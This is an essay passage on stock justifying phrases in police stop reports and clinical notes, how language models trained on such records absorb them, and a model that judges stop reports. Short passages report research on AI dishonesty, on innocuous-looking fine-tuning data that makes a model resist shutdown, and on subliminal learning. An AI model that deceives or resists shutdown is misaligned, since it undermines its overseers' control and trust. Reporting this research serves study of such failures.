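Grunwald and Fagan suggest that officers may have added the phrase to make their weakest stops look lawful. Another possibility is that officers who believed an area was dangerous stopped people there on weaker grounds, as *Wardlow* to some extent allows. That would also lower the arrest rate, even if officers filled in the forms honestly. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because they include only the people officers stopped. Under either explanation, a reader would be wrong to take the phrase as a sign that the person was more likely to be armed.

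The study covers one department before a federal court ordered it to change its practices, and Fagan had been an expert witness for the plaintiffs in that case. Officers filled in the forms after the stops, when they could look for reasons they did not have at the time. Grunwald and Fagan therefore treat the forms mainly as evidence of what officers would tell a court. A defense lawyer can usually obtain the form and use it to challenge an officer whose testimony differs, which gives officers a reason to tick any justification they may later want to give.

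### The return to written explanations

In 2013, a federal judge ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the city's stop practices violated the Constitution, ordered reforms that included body cameras, and appointed a monitor to oversee them. Testimony in the case showed how broadly the box for "furtive movements" could be applied. *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes one officer whose examples included changing direction, looking over one's shoulder, adjusting a belt, stuttering, and turning part of the body away. The judge held that the phrase could not justify a stop unless the officer could describe the movement more specifically.

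In March 2016, the monitor filed a new form that encouraged officers to write out their reasons. Newsday (2016) reported that the form was meant to get officers to rely less on checkboxes with overused explanations such as "furtive movement," and that the department planned to distribute 50,000 copies within four to six weeks.

A written account should be easier to check than a ticked box. If an officer writes that a man "kept his right hand pressed against his jacket pocket," a supervisor can look for that in the video. But this helps only if supervisors look, and the best evidence suggests that they seldom caught a bad stop. For *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a study by CUNY ISLG, a research institute at the City University of New York, retired judges reviewed body-camera recordings from the spring of 2022 together with the officers' paperwork. In a sample of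 1,178 reported stops, the judges found 117 that lacked reasonable suspicion, while supervisors had found 11.

The judges were most critical of stops that officers based on their own observations. They found 46 percent of these unconstitutional, compared with 11 percent of stops that followed a call for service or information from a witness or complainant. When officers act on their own observations, a reviewer often has no caller's or witness's account to compare with the report.

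Officers failed to file a report for 23 percent of the people they stopped in encounters they had recorded as stops. Anyone who studies the reports or trains a model on them is therefore missing those people. The judges found reported and unreported stops constitutional at almost the same rate, 72 and 71 percent, so the missing reports probably do not make the reported stops look better than the rest.

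### Repeated descriptions in 2025

Written explanations can become as standardized as checkboxes. *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026) reviews stops from 2025 by specialized units, which patrol in unmarked cars and often look for guns. Officers in these units frequently reported a "rectangular bulge," an "L-shaped object" or something with a straight edge that looked like part of a gun. Denerstein, the current monitor, accepts that such descriptions, if true, justify a stop for illegal weapon possession, but she is concerned that they are boilerplate, the same wording reused for different events.

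Two reports from January 7, 2025, describe stops that the same team made 18 minutes apart. In both, a man in a "high crime area with known gang activity" looks directly at the police vehicle, becomes nervous and walks faster, and a straight-edged object, "at least 3 inches long and dense," stretches his clothing slightly as if it were heavy. Different officers wrote the reports, and the same supervisor reviewed both. The officers felt no weapon on the first man, while the second was carrying a toy pistol. A reader could not have guessed from the descriptions which man had something shaped like a gun.

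Another pair of stop reports comes from a different team in November. One man had a rectangular bulge in the side of a bag, and four days later another man had one in his pocket. Both bulges supposedly resembled the outline of a firearm, and both searches found nothing.

The monitor's team compares these accounts with video. Each month it draws a random sample of 100 reports that the department's auditors have already examined. Two team members independently review each report and its video, and if they disagree, the deputy monitor decides. The department can contest the result before the monitor makes a final decision. The team accepts what the officer wrote unless it clearly conflicts with the video.

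That rule is reasonable because an officer may have seen something that the camera missed. But a slight bulge in dark clothing may not be visible on video, and then the written description stands. Denerstein found that 83 percent of the specialized units' stops in 2025 were lawful, compared with 94 percent for other officers. Some of the stops in that 83 percent probably depend on descriptions that nobody could confirm. If officers reported bulges that were not there, the true share of lawful stops would be lower. Her report gives examples of repeated wording but doesn't estimate how common it is, so the size of any error is unknown.

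Denerstein examined 365 stops that these units had started themselves on suspicion of illegal weapon possession. Officers made an arrest for that offense in 8.7 percent of the stops she judged lawful and 3.6 percent of those she judged unlawful. The 3.6 percent represents only two arrests, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A low arrest rate does not by itself make the stops illegal. Fagan and Geller cite a 2014 dissent in which Justice Antonin Scalia suggested that officers might need to be right at least 5 or perhaps 10 percent of the time. A rate of 8.7 percent could meet that standard, but it still means that more than nine in ten of the lawful stops did not end in a weapons arrest. Not every report in the group mentioned a bulge or an L-shaped object, but training data made up of such reports would probably describe objects resembling guns far more often than guns.

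### The rise of "blading"

Denerstein prints nine reports as examples of problematic wording. None contains the word "furtive," but five say that someone was "blading" or began to "blade" his body. *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion* presents the spread of this term as part of a recurring cycle in which courts accept a vague phrase, police use it more often, and scholars and some judges criticize it. Its use then declines, and another phrase replaces it.

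The article reviews five years of state and federal decisions and finds three meanings of "blading." One is turning or moving away from the police, as if to hide something. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the word to a man whose body was turned 10 to 15 degrees from the officer. The North Carolina Supreme Court accepted it as a description of a driver who leaned across to his center console for documents during a traffic stop. A dissenting justice pointed out that the driver was a large man who had to reach across his body, and that a second officer was standing at the passenger window, so the driver was hardly hiding the movement.

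Other courts use "blading" specifically for concealing a gun. In a Delaware case, an officer testified that a man was "turning and blading" his right side away while holding his right arm close to his body. The officer called this an unnatural movement typical of someone hiding a gun, and the state's supreme court found the stop justified.

"Blading" can also mean an aggressive stance. In a New York case, a state trooper used it for a "fighting" stance with one foot in front of the other. An officer in Alaska testified that blading was a danger sign that a person might be hiding something or taking up "some type of fighting posture."

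The article calls these meanings contradictory, since a person who is retreating is not preparing to attack. But a boxer and a man hiding a holster may both stand side-on. An officer who wrote that a man "turned his right side away from me" would be describing that posture. "Blading" adds a guess about his motive, and a judge who reads only that word cannot tell which guess the officer made.

The evidence that "blading" has replaced "furtive movement" is weaker than the evidence that "blading" is vague. The article states only a belief that the older phrase has declined, and does not count how often officers use either one. It also notes that its cases are a biased sample, because people usually challenge a stop in court only after police have found drugs or a weapon.

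In *Unfettered Suspicion and Racialized Policing*, Mejia (2026) reviewed 146 New York appellate decisions from the decade after *Floyd*. In more than 75 percent of them, the courts relied on factors such as furtive movement, flight, "blading" or presence in a high-crime area to justify more intrusive police action. These figures do not track each phrase over time, but they show that the older ones had not disappeared from the courts. "High crime area" also appears in five of Denerstein's nine examples, after years of criticism, so officers seem to have kept that phrase while adding a new one.

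The link between "blading" and "furtive movement" is more plausible. The officer who listed examples of furtive movements at the *Floyd* trial included turning part of the body away, which many officers now call blading. So at least some of the change looks like a new name for behavior the old box already covered. A developer who removed every mention of "furtive movement" from training records would have left the descriptions of blading in.

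### Why honest reports may sound alike

Police officers have legitimate reasons to use standard language. Courts have spent decades deciding which grounds justify a stop, and officers have to write with those decisions in mind. Officers with the same training and supervisors will also come to use similar terms.

Similar events also produce similar descriptions. A team that regularly looks for guns in pockets will often describe pockets, and a pistol's straight edges can make a rectangular bulge, so some repetition would appear even if every report were accurate. Fagan and Geller themselves accept that a heavy workload makes some patterned responses unavoidable.

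This defense does not explain why the use of "high-crime area" depended so much more on the officer than on the crime rate. It is harder to dismiss for "rectangular bulge," because there is no comparable count of how often officers who reported a bulge found an object of that shape. A bulge is also a claim about one person's clothing, unlike a box about the neighborhood, which an officer can tick out of habit. The unreliability of "high-crime area" is a reason to check the reports of bulges, but it does not show that officers invented them.

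Officers' memories can also make the reports inaccurate. Fagan and Geller point out that by the time officers write their reports, they may have discussed the stop with colleagues and often know whether their suspicions were right. An officer who found a gun may remember a bulge more clearly than he saw it. One who found nothing still has to explain the stop, and may sincerely recall more than he noticed at the time. The reports are therefore poor evidence of what officers were thinking. An inaccurate report is not necessarily a lie, but a sincere mistake is just as misleading as an invention to anyone using the report as a description of what happened.

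## How a language model learns a record's wording

Suppose a developer trains a language model on police stop reports, one of which includes the sentence "Subject looked toward the marked car and made a furtive movement." At each word, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the word the officer wrote more probable. The algorithm has no information about what happened on the street beyond the report's text, so it would make the same adjustment even if the man was only scratching his neck.

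Over many reports, these adjustments move the model's probabilities toward how often the writers chose each wording. The algorithm usually scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a confident wrong guess receives a large penalty. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the writers' frequencies. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with unlimited data and flexibility, a model ends up with the exact average of its writers' probabilities.

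An officer might write "furtive movement" because a man seemed to be hiding something, because colleagues use the phrase for any quick motion, or because judges have accepted it before. The wording is the same in each case, and officers don't record why they chose it. From the phrase alone, the model can't tell whether a use comes from the legal threshold or from what the person did. Context sometimes offers a clue, such as an insurer's name at the top of a clinical note. But a model that picked up this clue would write the better-paying diagnosis more often for that insurer's patients, because the doctors did.

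### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. A fact F holds in 10 percent of events, and writers use a threshold term T in 90 percent of the events where it holds. When F does not hold, they use T 5 percent of the time if nothing depends on the wording, and 40 percent of the time if T helps the record pass a threshold.

| Per 1,000 events (invented) | No incentive | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
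| T written, F present | 90 | 90 |
| T written, F absent | 45 | 360 |
| All records with T | 135 | 450 |
| Chance of F, given T | 67% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of T | 18 | 2.25 |

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the term T points to the fact F. It is the rate of T when F holds divided by the rate when F is absent. When the second rate rises from 0.05 to 0.40, the ratio falls from 0.90/0.05 = 18 to 0.90/0.40 = 2.25. The odds of F are 1 to 9 before anyone reads the record. Multiplying them by 18 gives 2 to 1, or 67 percent, and multiplying them by 2.25 gives 1 to 4, or 20 percent. The term becomes much weaker evidence of F because the writers use it more often for the 900 events without F, even though they describe events with F exactly as before.

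A model trained on the records with the incentive learns to give T a probability of 40 percent when F is absent. A model that gives T a probability *p* in those events has an average training penalty of −0.4 ln *p* − 0.6 ln(1 − *p*), which is about 1.23 when *p* is 5 percent and 0.67 when *p* is 40 percent. Further training on these records would therefore move a more careful model, such as one that gives T a probability of 5 percent, toward the writers' habit.

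### From probabilities to a finished record

The software then turns the probabilities into words. Suppose the only choices are T and a plain description. If the software *samples*, meaning it picks at random according to the probabilities, T appears in 40 percent of drafts about events without F, the same share as in the writers' records.

If the software always picks the most likely wording instead, T disappears from those drafts, because the plain description has a probability of 60 percent. T still appears in every draft about an event with F, so the model is more accurate than the writers it learned from. But if the incentive had raised the writers' rate to 55 percent, the same setting would put T in every draft. Many systems use a *temperature* setting between these two methods. A temperature of 0.5 lowers a 40 percent chance of T to 31 percent and raises a 55 percent chance to 60 percent.

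The cutoff at one half applies only when there are two possible wordings. A stock phrase usually competes with many plain descriptions, such as "turned away" or "put his hand in his pocket." If 40 percent of officers write "furtive movement" and the other 60 percent split evenly among six plain descriptions, each description gets only 10 percent, so a model that always picks the most likely wording would write "furtive movement" every time. In practice, software chooses one word or fragment at a time, so the result also depends on which descriptions begin with the same words. Some phrases exceed one half anyway, such as "high-crime area," which New York officers ticked in 59 percent of the stops described earlier.

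### Four routes into the output

An *unsupported term* is a threshold term used in a record when independent evidence does not show the fact it names. It can enter a model's output through the training text, labels taken from billing or legal decisions, rewards, or the prompt. Removing it from one of these sources will not help much if it also enters through another.

To find out whether the training text causes a model to overuse a term, a developer could train two copies of the model on records of similar events. The first copy's records would come from writers with an incentive to use the term, and the second's from writers without one. The developer would then give both copies the same neutral prompt. If only the first copy overuses the term, the overuse came from the training text.

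Models that give a verdict, such as a billing code or a judgment that a stop was lawful, depend on *labels*, the answers that developers attach to training examples. Labels often come from past decisions. Coders assign a code because the doctor wrote the diagnosis, so a label from billing data repeats the doctor's wording and is not an independent check on it. In the invented example, if every record with T were labeled "F," four in five of those labels would be wrong.

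Labels with few errors can still mislead if most of the errors go in the same direction. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated annotators recording adverse events in a drug trial. One annotator's random errors shrank the estimated effect to about 0.62. Two others were more accurate overall, but each undercounted adverse events in only one of the trial's two groups, and their labels gave estimates of 0.37 (far too low) and 1.43 (far too high). To test whether a model has learned such errors from its labels, a developer could retrain it on the same records with labels based on independent evidence and see whether its verdicts change.

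Reward training can make a term more common than it was in the training text. Suppose reviewers compare pairs of draft notes and choose the one with T 70 percent of the time. Developers often train a second program, a *reward model*, to predict such choices. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the difference between the two drafts' rewards at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference is the same whether reviewers liked T because it was accurate or because insurers pay for it. Reward training then multiplies the odds of T by a factor that grows with the difference. If the factor is 7/3, the rate of T in events without F rises from 40 to 61 percent.

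*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks can tolerate a lot of random error in labels, but that a reward model will probably absorb a bias that raters share. The argument is plausible, though the paper supports it only with theory and has no experiment of its own. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a related kind of reward by training two small models, Qwen and Llama, on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent for Qwen and from 2.28 to 2.41 percent for Llama. When they also trained Llama on the customers' comments, its share reached 2.60 percent. Under that method, however, Llama's rate of disinformation in social media posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

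Rewarding approval can increase false statements, but the increases in sales were small and the effect did not appear in every task. A reward based on paid insurance claims would also measure acceptance rather than accuracy, but results from sales pitches don't show how large its effect would be. A developer could isolate that effect by comparing the model's outputs on the same inputs just before and just after reward training.

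A model can pick up a term from its prompt without further training. Clinics often include earlier notes in the prompt. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when those notes contain a doubtful diagnosis. Using records from 300 hospital admissions, they had one model reword a passage and then add an unconfirmed diagnosis as a possibility. Another model summarized the stay with and without the addition. The added diagnosis carried over into 24.6 percent of the main model's summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and into 16.1 percent when it does not.

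The summaries almost always kept the word "possible" or something like it, so the model was repeating uncertainty rather than turning it into a firm diagnosis. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the insertions judged only 14 to be truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 still reached the summaries, and the clinician thought five were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or changes in care. Prompts are the easiest route to check, because a developer can remove the old notes, the template or the billing instruction one at a time without changing the model.

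### Which facts go in

A model can also learn which facts to leave out. Suppose, in another invented example, that a patient has one low oxygen reading and a normal one an hour later. Doctors mention the low reading in 95 percent of such notes and the normal one in 30 percent. A model that samples will include the two readings at about those rates. If the software always takes the more likely choice, every note will include the low reading and none will include the normal one. Each sentence would be true, so a reviewer who checked each one against the chart would find nothing wrong.

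More data does not fix omissions of this kind if all the writers leave out the same things. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from pictures and their captions. People seldom mention in a caption how many objects a picture shows or where the objects are relative to one another. The paper estimates that only 0.1 percent of the roughly two billion captions in one collection contained useful spatial language. On tests of spatial position, counting, negation and time, open-source models scored an average of 54 points below people, and neither larger models nor more captions solved the problem. Caption writers skip these details because they seem obvious, whereas doctors and police officers may skip facts because those facts weaken the case for a payment or a stop. In both cases, the model has few examples of the missing facts to learn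 from.

Pressure can affect a model's choice of facts differently from its choice of words. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models three favorable and three adverse facts and asked for a short summary to help someone make a decision. They ran each of 160 scenarios twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with one that stated an institution's goal, such as raising enrollment. Across 12 model configurations, the goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included. The selection score, the share of favorable facts included minus the share of adverse ones, changed by −0.004 to 0.031. Adding or dropping one fact changes a summary's score by a third of a point, so even the largest shift amounts to about one fact in every eleven summaries.

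Wording changed much more. The researchers scored each mention of a fact as 1 if its wording favored the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. For example, describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" favors the goal. The average score rose by between 0.146 and 0.305. Favorable facts also tended to move toward the start of the summary. However, a summary has room for six facts, while a note on a half-hour medical visit has to leave out most of what people said. The choice of what to include could therefore matter more in clinical notes than in this test.

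### Experiments on habits learned in fine-tuning

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a model trained on professional records learns to overuse threshold terms. Some papers treat a similar effect as likely. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that a model trained on officers' statements with victim-blaming language could repeat it. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* asserts that AI notes reflect the biases of the human notes behind them. The evidence that fine-tuning passes on unstated habits comes from other kinds of text.

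*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 they had charged over allegedly deliberate fires. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. A threshold term similarly turns a vague event into a more serious one with legal meaning. The researchers trained copies of a model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text. They repeated each condition three times and asked every copy 12 questions about the fires.

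Copies of the model trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to the ten questions that never mentioned arson. When the number and the wording were varied separately, the word "arrests" led to false claims even in posts that gave the correct figure of 24, so the wording had an effect of its own. Comparing false posts with corrected ones is the right design for this question, but the sample is small, and the three copies trained on false posts varied widely, with 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12. The posts also repeated one claim about one event, while stop reports apply the same phrase to thousands of different people.

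Training can also pass on less obvious habits. Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, reports that the company removed that training. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misconduct in a simulated retail business, but it earned less there because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. This case involves practice tasks rather than professional records, but it shows that a developer can discover such a side effect only after training.

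Reading the training data may not reveal such effects in advance. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in one of eight unrelated ways, such as making it resist shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the effect correctly in 63 percent of trials and a leading language model in 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because the team searched for datasets with such side effects, the collection cannot show how often ordinary data has them.

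Threshold terms appear openly in the text, so they should be easier for a model to learn than traits passed on through *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's fondness for cats, for instance, from number sequences that never mention them. Fine-tuning is known to teach a model visible style from fairly few examples. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that about 2,000 passages from books of 1905–1914 were enough to bring a modern model's apparent style close to that period, though the paper calls the test "not a very sensitive" one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to one fine-tuning method, LoRA. Even if that is right, the record-keeping problem does not depend on subliminal learning, and the finding gives no reason to think that models ignore words they see thousands of times.

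Some evidence comes from real clinics, though it cannot show what a model learned in training. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed, searching both for 251 terms that can stigmatize patients. At least one term appeared in 21.4 percent of the drafts and 24.0 percent of the final versions. These rates probably overstate how often the notes stigmatize patients, because the list includes ordinary words such as "control," the most frequent match. The terms in the drafts could also have come from what was said during the visit. Still, the comparison is evidence against assuming that clinicians' edits remove stigmatizing wording, which matters if a developer later trains on the edited notes.

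### When averaging removes errors

A model that learns from many writers can average out their individual mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their chess models on online games by players below a certain rating. When set to almost always play the move they predicted as most likely, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Weak players make different blunders, so a good move can still be the most common one. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to less variety in its data.

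Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found an even larger gain with 100 simulated writers describing a fictional world. Each writer had only 20 percent of the facts right, but the model got more than 80 percent right when it gave its most likely answer. The writers' errors were independent, so their wrong answers were scattered and the right answer was the most common. When the researchers sampled from the model instead, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20 percent.

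A shared incentive pushes the errors toward the same answer. If half of those writers' errors had been the same false answer, it would have made up 40 percent of all answers, against 20 percent for the truth, and the model would have given it every time. More records from the same writers would only make the false answer's lead more certain. Abreu and colleagues note that people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent.

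Averaging can still help if enough writers have no incentive to use T without F. Suppose half the writers use T in 60 percent of events without F and the other half use it in 5 percent. The combined rate is 32.5 percent, so if the only alternative to T is one plain description, the plain description would be more likely. This requires writers whose habits differ, and they may be hard to find where hospitals copy their competitors or officers train together.

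### Transcripts and published criticism

A stronger objection is that many systems do not rely on training alone. An AI scribe, software that drafts a note from a recorded medical visit, also has a transcript of what people said. If the patient talks easily in full sentences, the scribe should be less likely to write "acute respiratory failure."

How much a transcript changes the model's wording depends on how the model learned to use transcripts. Suppose a developer fine-tunes it on transcripts paired with notes from the incentivized writers in the invented example. When a transcript does not show whether F holds, the model gives T its overall probability of 45 percent. When the transcript rules F out, the probability falls only to 40 percent, because those writers still used T in 40 percent of such cases. If the notes came from writers with no incentive, the probability would fall from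 13.5 to 5 percent. A transcript can also lack the deciding fact, because people may not read an oxygen level aloud or describe where a man put his hand.

The objection is more convincing for a general model that was not fine-tuned on such records and works from a full transcript and a neutral prompt. It learned the term's meaning from textbooks and other sources, so it is less likely to copy one group's habit. But in the *JANUS* experiment, the models were given all the relevant facts, and a stated goal still changed how they described them.

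A general model has probably also trained on court opinions and articles that criticize phrases such as "furtive movement." No one seems to have tested directly whether this makes it avoid them. It may not, because the criticism appears in law reviews rather than in the stop reports that use the phrase. A model asked for a stop report will tend to produce what such reports usually contain, even if it can explain the criticism.

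Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap in a separate experiment. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick capitals in a guessing game. For one small model, training on the false statements switched the pick from the true capital to the false one in 18 games. In 12 of those games, the model still rated the true capital as more likely when the researchers tested it directly. Asking a model what is wrong with "furtive movement" may therefore be a poor way to predict whether it will write the phrase in a report.

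## A model trained to judge police stops from officers' reports

Developers can also train a language model to judge records instead of writing them. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi fine-tuned models to decide whether a police officer's account of a stop showed reasonable suspicion. Attorneys who read the same accounts provided the labels. This is the clearest case so far of a model trained on text that people wrote to meet a legal threshold. The best model agrees with the attorneys about nine times in ten, but neither the labels nor the model's decisions involved checking whether the accounts were true.

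### The reports and the attorneys

The data cover about a million pedestrian stops in a large American city from 2012 to 2023 (an earlier version of the paper gives 2014 to 2024). Officers wrote a short narrative to justify each stop. A small group of attorneys read a random sample and marked each stop as having or lacking reasonable suspicion. After the researchers dropped unclear cases, 41,332 stops remained, of which the attorneys had judged 80.3 percent lawful. They also judged 7,795 frisks separately and found 73.6 percent lawful.

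In one narrative, the officer wrote only that a man was "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school, and the attorneys rejected it. They accepted another about a man who matched the description of someone breaking into a building, although he turned out to work for a subcontractor there. Accepting it is consistent with the law, because an officer can reasonably suspect an innocent person.

Abrams and Choi do not name the city, but their instructions to the models mention a "PPD consent decree," and the details match Philadelphia. Attorneys sued that city over its stops, and since a 2011 settlement they have reviewed samples of police reports for the court. Abrams has served as their statistical expert. The ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Plaintiffs' Tenth Report to Court on Stop and Frisk Practices* (2020) explains that the attorneys "fully credit" what the officer wrote and find reasonable suspicion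 in close cases. The city's auditors also judge from the narrative. The City of Philadelphia told the court in 2020 that its auditors count a stop as lacking reasonable suspicion if the narrative is insufficient.

### Training and accuracy

In the earlier version, Abrams and Choi fine-tuned Llama 3, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They trained it on 55 percent of the stops, used 15 percent to choose settings and kept 30 percent for testing. Each prompt contained a narrative and the question of whether the officer had reasonable suspicion. The later version adds OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and describes a split of 80, 10 and 10 percent. The researchers compared the models with three older statistical methods that count words regardless of order, and with a law student they had trained for the task.

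| | Accuracy on stops | Accuracy on most confident half of stops | Accuracy on frisks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 90.1% | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 87.9% | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| Random forest (word counts) | 83.6% | 94.3% | 76.9% |
| Logistic regression (word counts) | 83.4% | 95.1% | 74.7% |
| Linear probability model (word counts) | 80.6% | 94.2% | 54.7% |
| Law student | 77.0% | 93.5% | 52.0% |
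| Calling everything lawful | 80.3% | – | 73.6% |

The last row matters because most stops were judged lawful. Abrams and Choi treat 80.3 percent as the police's own accuracy, assuming that officers believed all their stops were lawful. A program that approved every report would get the same score. It would make about 20 errors per 100 stops, compared with about 10 for GPT-4.1.

The published accuracy and F1 score (a measure that ignores correctly rejected stops) imply that in about 6 of those 10 errors, the model passed a stop that the attorneys rejected. The attorneys rejected about 20 of every 100 stops, so the model misses roughly three in ten of the stops that an audit is meant to find.

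The model is wrong more often when it is less confident. The researchers measured confidence by how far the model's probability of "lawful" was from 50 percent. GPT-4.1 can reach 95 percent accuracy on the 85 percent of stops where it is most confident, but it is only about 62 percent accurate on the rest, which people would need to review. For frisks, it can reach 95 percent accuracy on only 43.5 percent of cases. The frisk models had far fewer examples to learn from, and the legal question is harder, since suspicion of a crime is not enough to justify a frisk.

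Abrams and Choi also gave a newer model, GPT-5.2, detailed legal instructions without fine-tuning it. They report an accuracy of 81.5 percent on stops and conclude that fine-tuning is important. But the earlier version of the paper lists the same five scores for a different model, o3, so at least one set may be mislabeled. The comparison deserves little weight until they explain this.

### When attorneys disagree

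Abrams and Choi treat the attorneys' answers as correct, though they acknowledge that reasonable suspicion is partly a matter of judgment. Only one of the attorneys assessed each stop, so Abrams and Choi cannot tell how often these attorneys would have agreed with one another. An attorney for the city also judged 1,311 of the stops, and the two sides agreed on 1,140 of those (87.0 percent), slightly less often than GPT-4.1 agreed with the plaintiffs' side.

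This could mean the model is close to the best possible score. But the researchers point out that opposing attorneys have reasons to disagree. The model trained on only one side's answers, so it may have learned that side's habits in close cases.

The two attorneys agreed on 65.4 percent of stops in the eighth of the sample where the model was least confident, and on 95.6 percent in the eighth where it was most confident. The model therefore seems to be less confident about reports that are legally difficult. This does not help with false reports, because both attorneys read the same text.

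### What the label measures

Suppose a man outside a corner store hands a friend a lighter, glances at a passing patrol car and goes inside. An officer stops him and could write either of these invented reports:

- "Male standing in high-drug area looked at police, acted nervous and entered store. Male stopped for investigation."
- "Police observed male hand small object to second male in exchange for US currency. Male entered store on seeing police. Male stopped for investigation."

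The first report is vague but contains no invented conduct. It fails under the criteria that Abrams and Choi gave GPT-5.2, because nervousness and a high-drug area are not enough. The second report passes because it describes the officer seeing a drug sale, which is enough under the criteria, but no money changed hands. The man did the same thing in both cases, and the officer had no grounds to stop him. An attorney who had only the text would probably label the first report unlawful and the second lawful, and a model that gave the same answers would score two out of two.

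The criteria require the model to accept the facts as reported: "Do not invent facts or discount ones that are written, even if implausible." This is a sensible way to get consistent answers about a text, but a stop described in a false, well-phrased report will count as lawful.

A justified stop can also be labeled unjustified. An officer might stop a man who fits a robbery victim's description and forget to write the description down. The plaintiffs' attorneys list missing descriptions among the reasons that stops fail their review. When an internal audit found that 35 percent of patrol officers' pedestrian stops lacked reasonable suspicion, the city blamed "incomplete paperwork, improper narratives," according to the *Bailey Fifth Report to Court and Monitor on Stop and Frisk Practices* (2015).

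The plaintiffs counted 33 percent of stops as lacking reasonable suspicion in 2015 and 16 percent in late 2019. Over the same years, the city trained officers in when to stop people and how to document stops, and pedestrian stops fell from 213,780 to 76,937. Officers probably made many fewer bad stops, but some of the improvement could come from better-written reports, and the labels can't be used to separate the two effects.

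### The case for an audit tool

Attorneys can review only a small share of a city's stops, but a model can read every report cheaply. Abrams and Choi ran GPT-4.1 on all 1,010,099 reports. After accounting for the officer, time and place, they estimated that stops of Black non-Hispanic men were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be illegal than stops of white non-Hispanic men. They also estimated that replacing the worst half of officers with median ones would lower the share of illegal stops by only 2.5 percentage points.

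Both estimates depend on how officers write. The researchers acknowledge that if the officers who make the most illegal stops also exaggerate the most, the estimated differences between officers will be too small. They also expect the racial gap to be an underestimate, because officers may embellish their reports more when they stop Black men.

The paper's main defense of relying on narratives is legal. *Terry* requires officers to point to specific facts, so a stop that an officer cannot explain is a legal problem in itself. This is a good reason to flag weak reports, but a strong report is not enough to clear a stop, because the facts in it also have to be true.

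Abrams and Choi also doubt that exaggeration is common. The narratives are mostly plain statements of fact, the department checks some of them against body-camera video, and officers have rarely faced consequences for an illegal stop. About a fifth of reports still fail, which would be odd if officers were determined to pass. That last point is persuasive for the years they studied, but it depends on the incentives staying weak. In late 2019 the department began disciplining officers for deficient reports, with a warning for a first violation and a possible suspension of 5 to 20 days for a third. The researchers say nearly all the penalties so far have been verbal warnings.

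Abrams and Choi know of only one earlier attempt, *Computationally Assessing Suspicion* (Oliver, Gray and colleagues, 2024), which used court opinions to try to predict how judges would rule on highway drug stops. They object that judges probably select facts that support their rulings. Their own data avoid part of this problem because the officers who wrote the reports did not choose the labels. But officers have much the same reason to select facts that support their stops.

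### Feedback to officers

The earlier version proposes a more ambitious use, in which an officer describes the grounds for a stop and immediately gets the model's assessment of whether they are sufficient. To estimate the benefit, Abrams and Choi ranked the test stops by Llama 3's probability that each was lawful. If officers had skipped the lowest-ranked 10 percent, the share of illegal stops would have fallen from 19.5 to 12.0 percent. Skipping the same number of stops using simple rules, such as not stopping people for loitering, would have lowered it only to 17.2 percent.

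These figures depend on officers following the advice and describing each stop as they would have without it. The researchers warn that officers might instead change their descriptions to get illegal stops past supervisors and courts. In the later version, they call live guidance speculative.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 stops lack grounds, and that the model passes 6 of those 20 on the first draft. If each rewrite of a rejected report has the same 30% chance of passing, about 13 of the 20 will have passed by the third version and 17 by the fifth. The department's failure rate would fall sharply even if officers made stops exactly as before. Officers could need fewer rewrites if they learned which wording the model accepts. In New York, the repeated reports of a "rectangular bulge" suggest how wording that satisfies reviewers can spread. Software that drafts police reports could also learn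 to produce such wording if its developers used the model's verdict as a reward.

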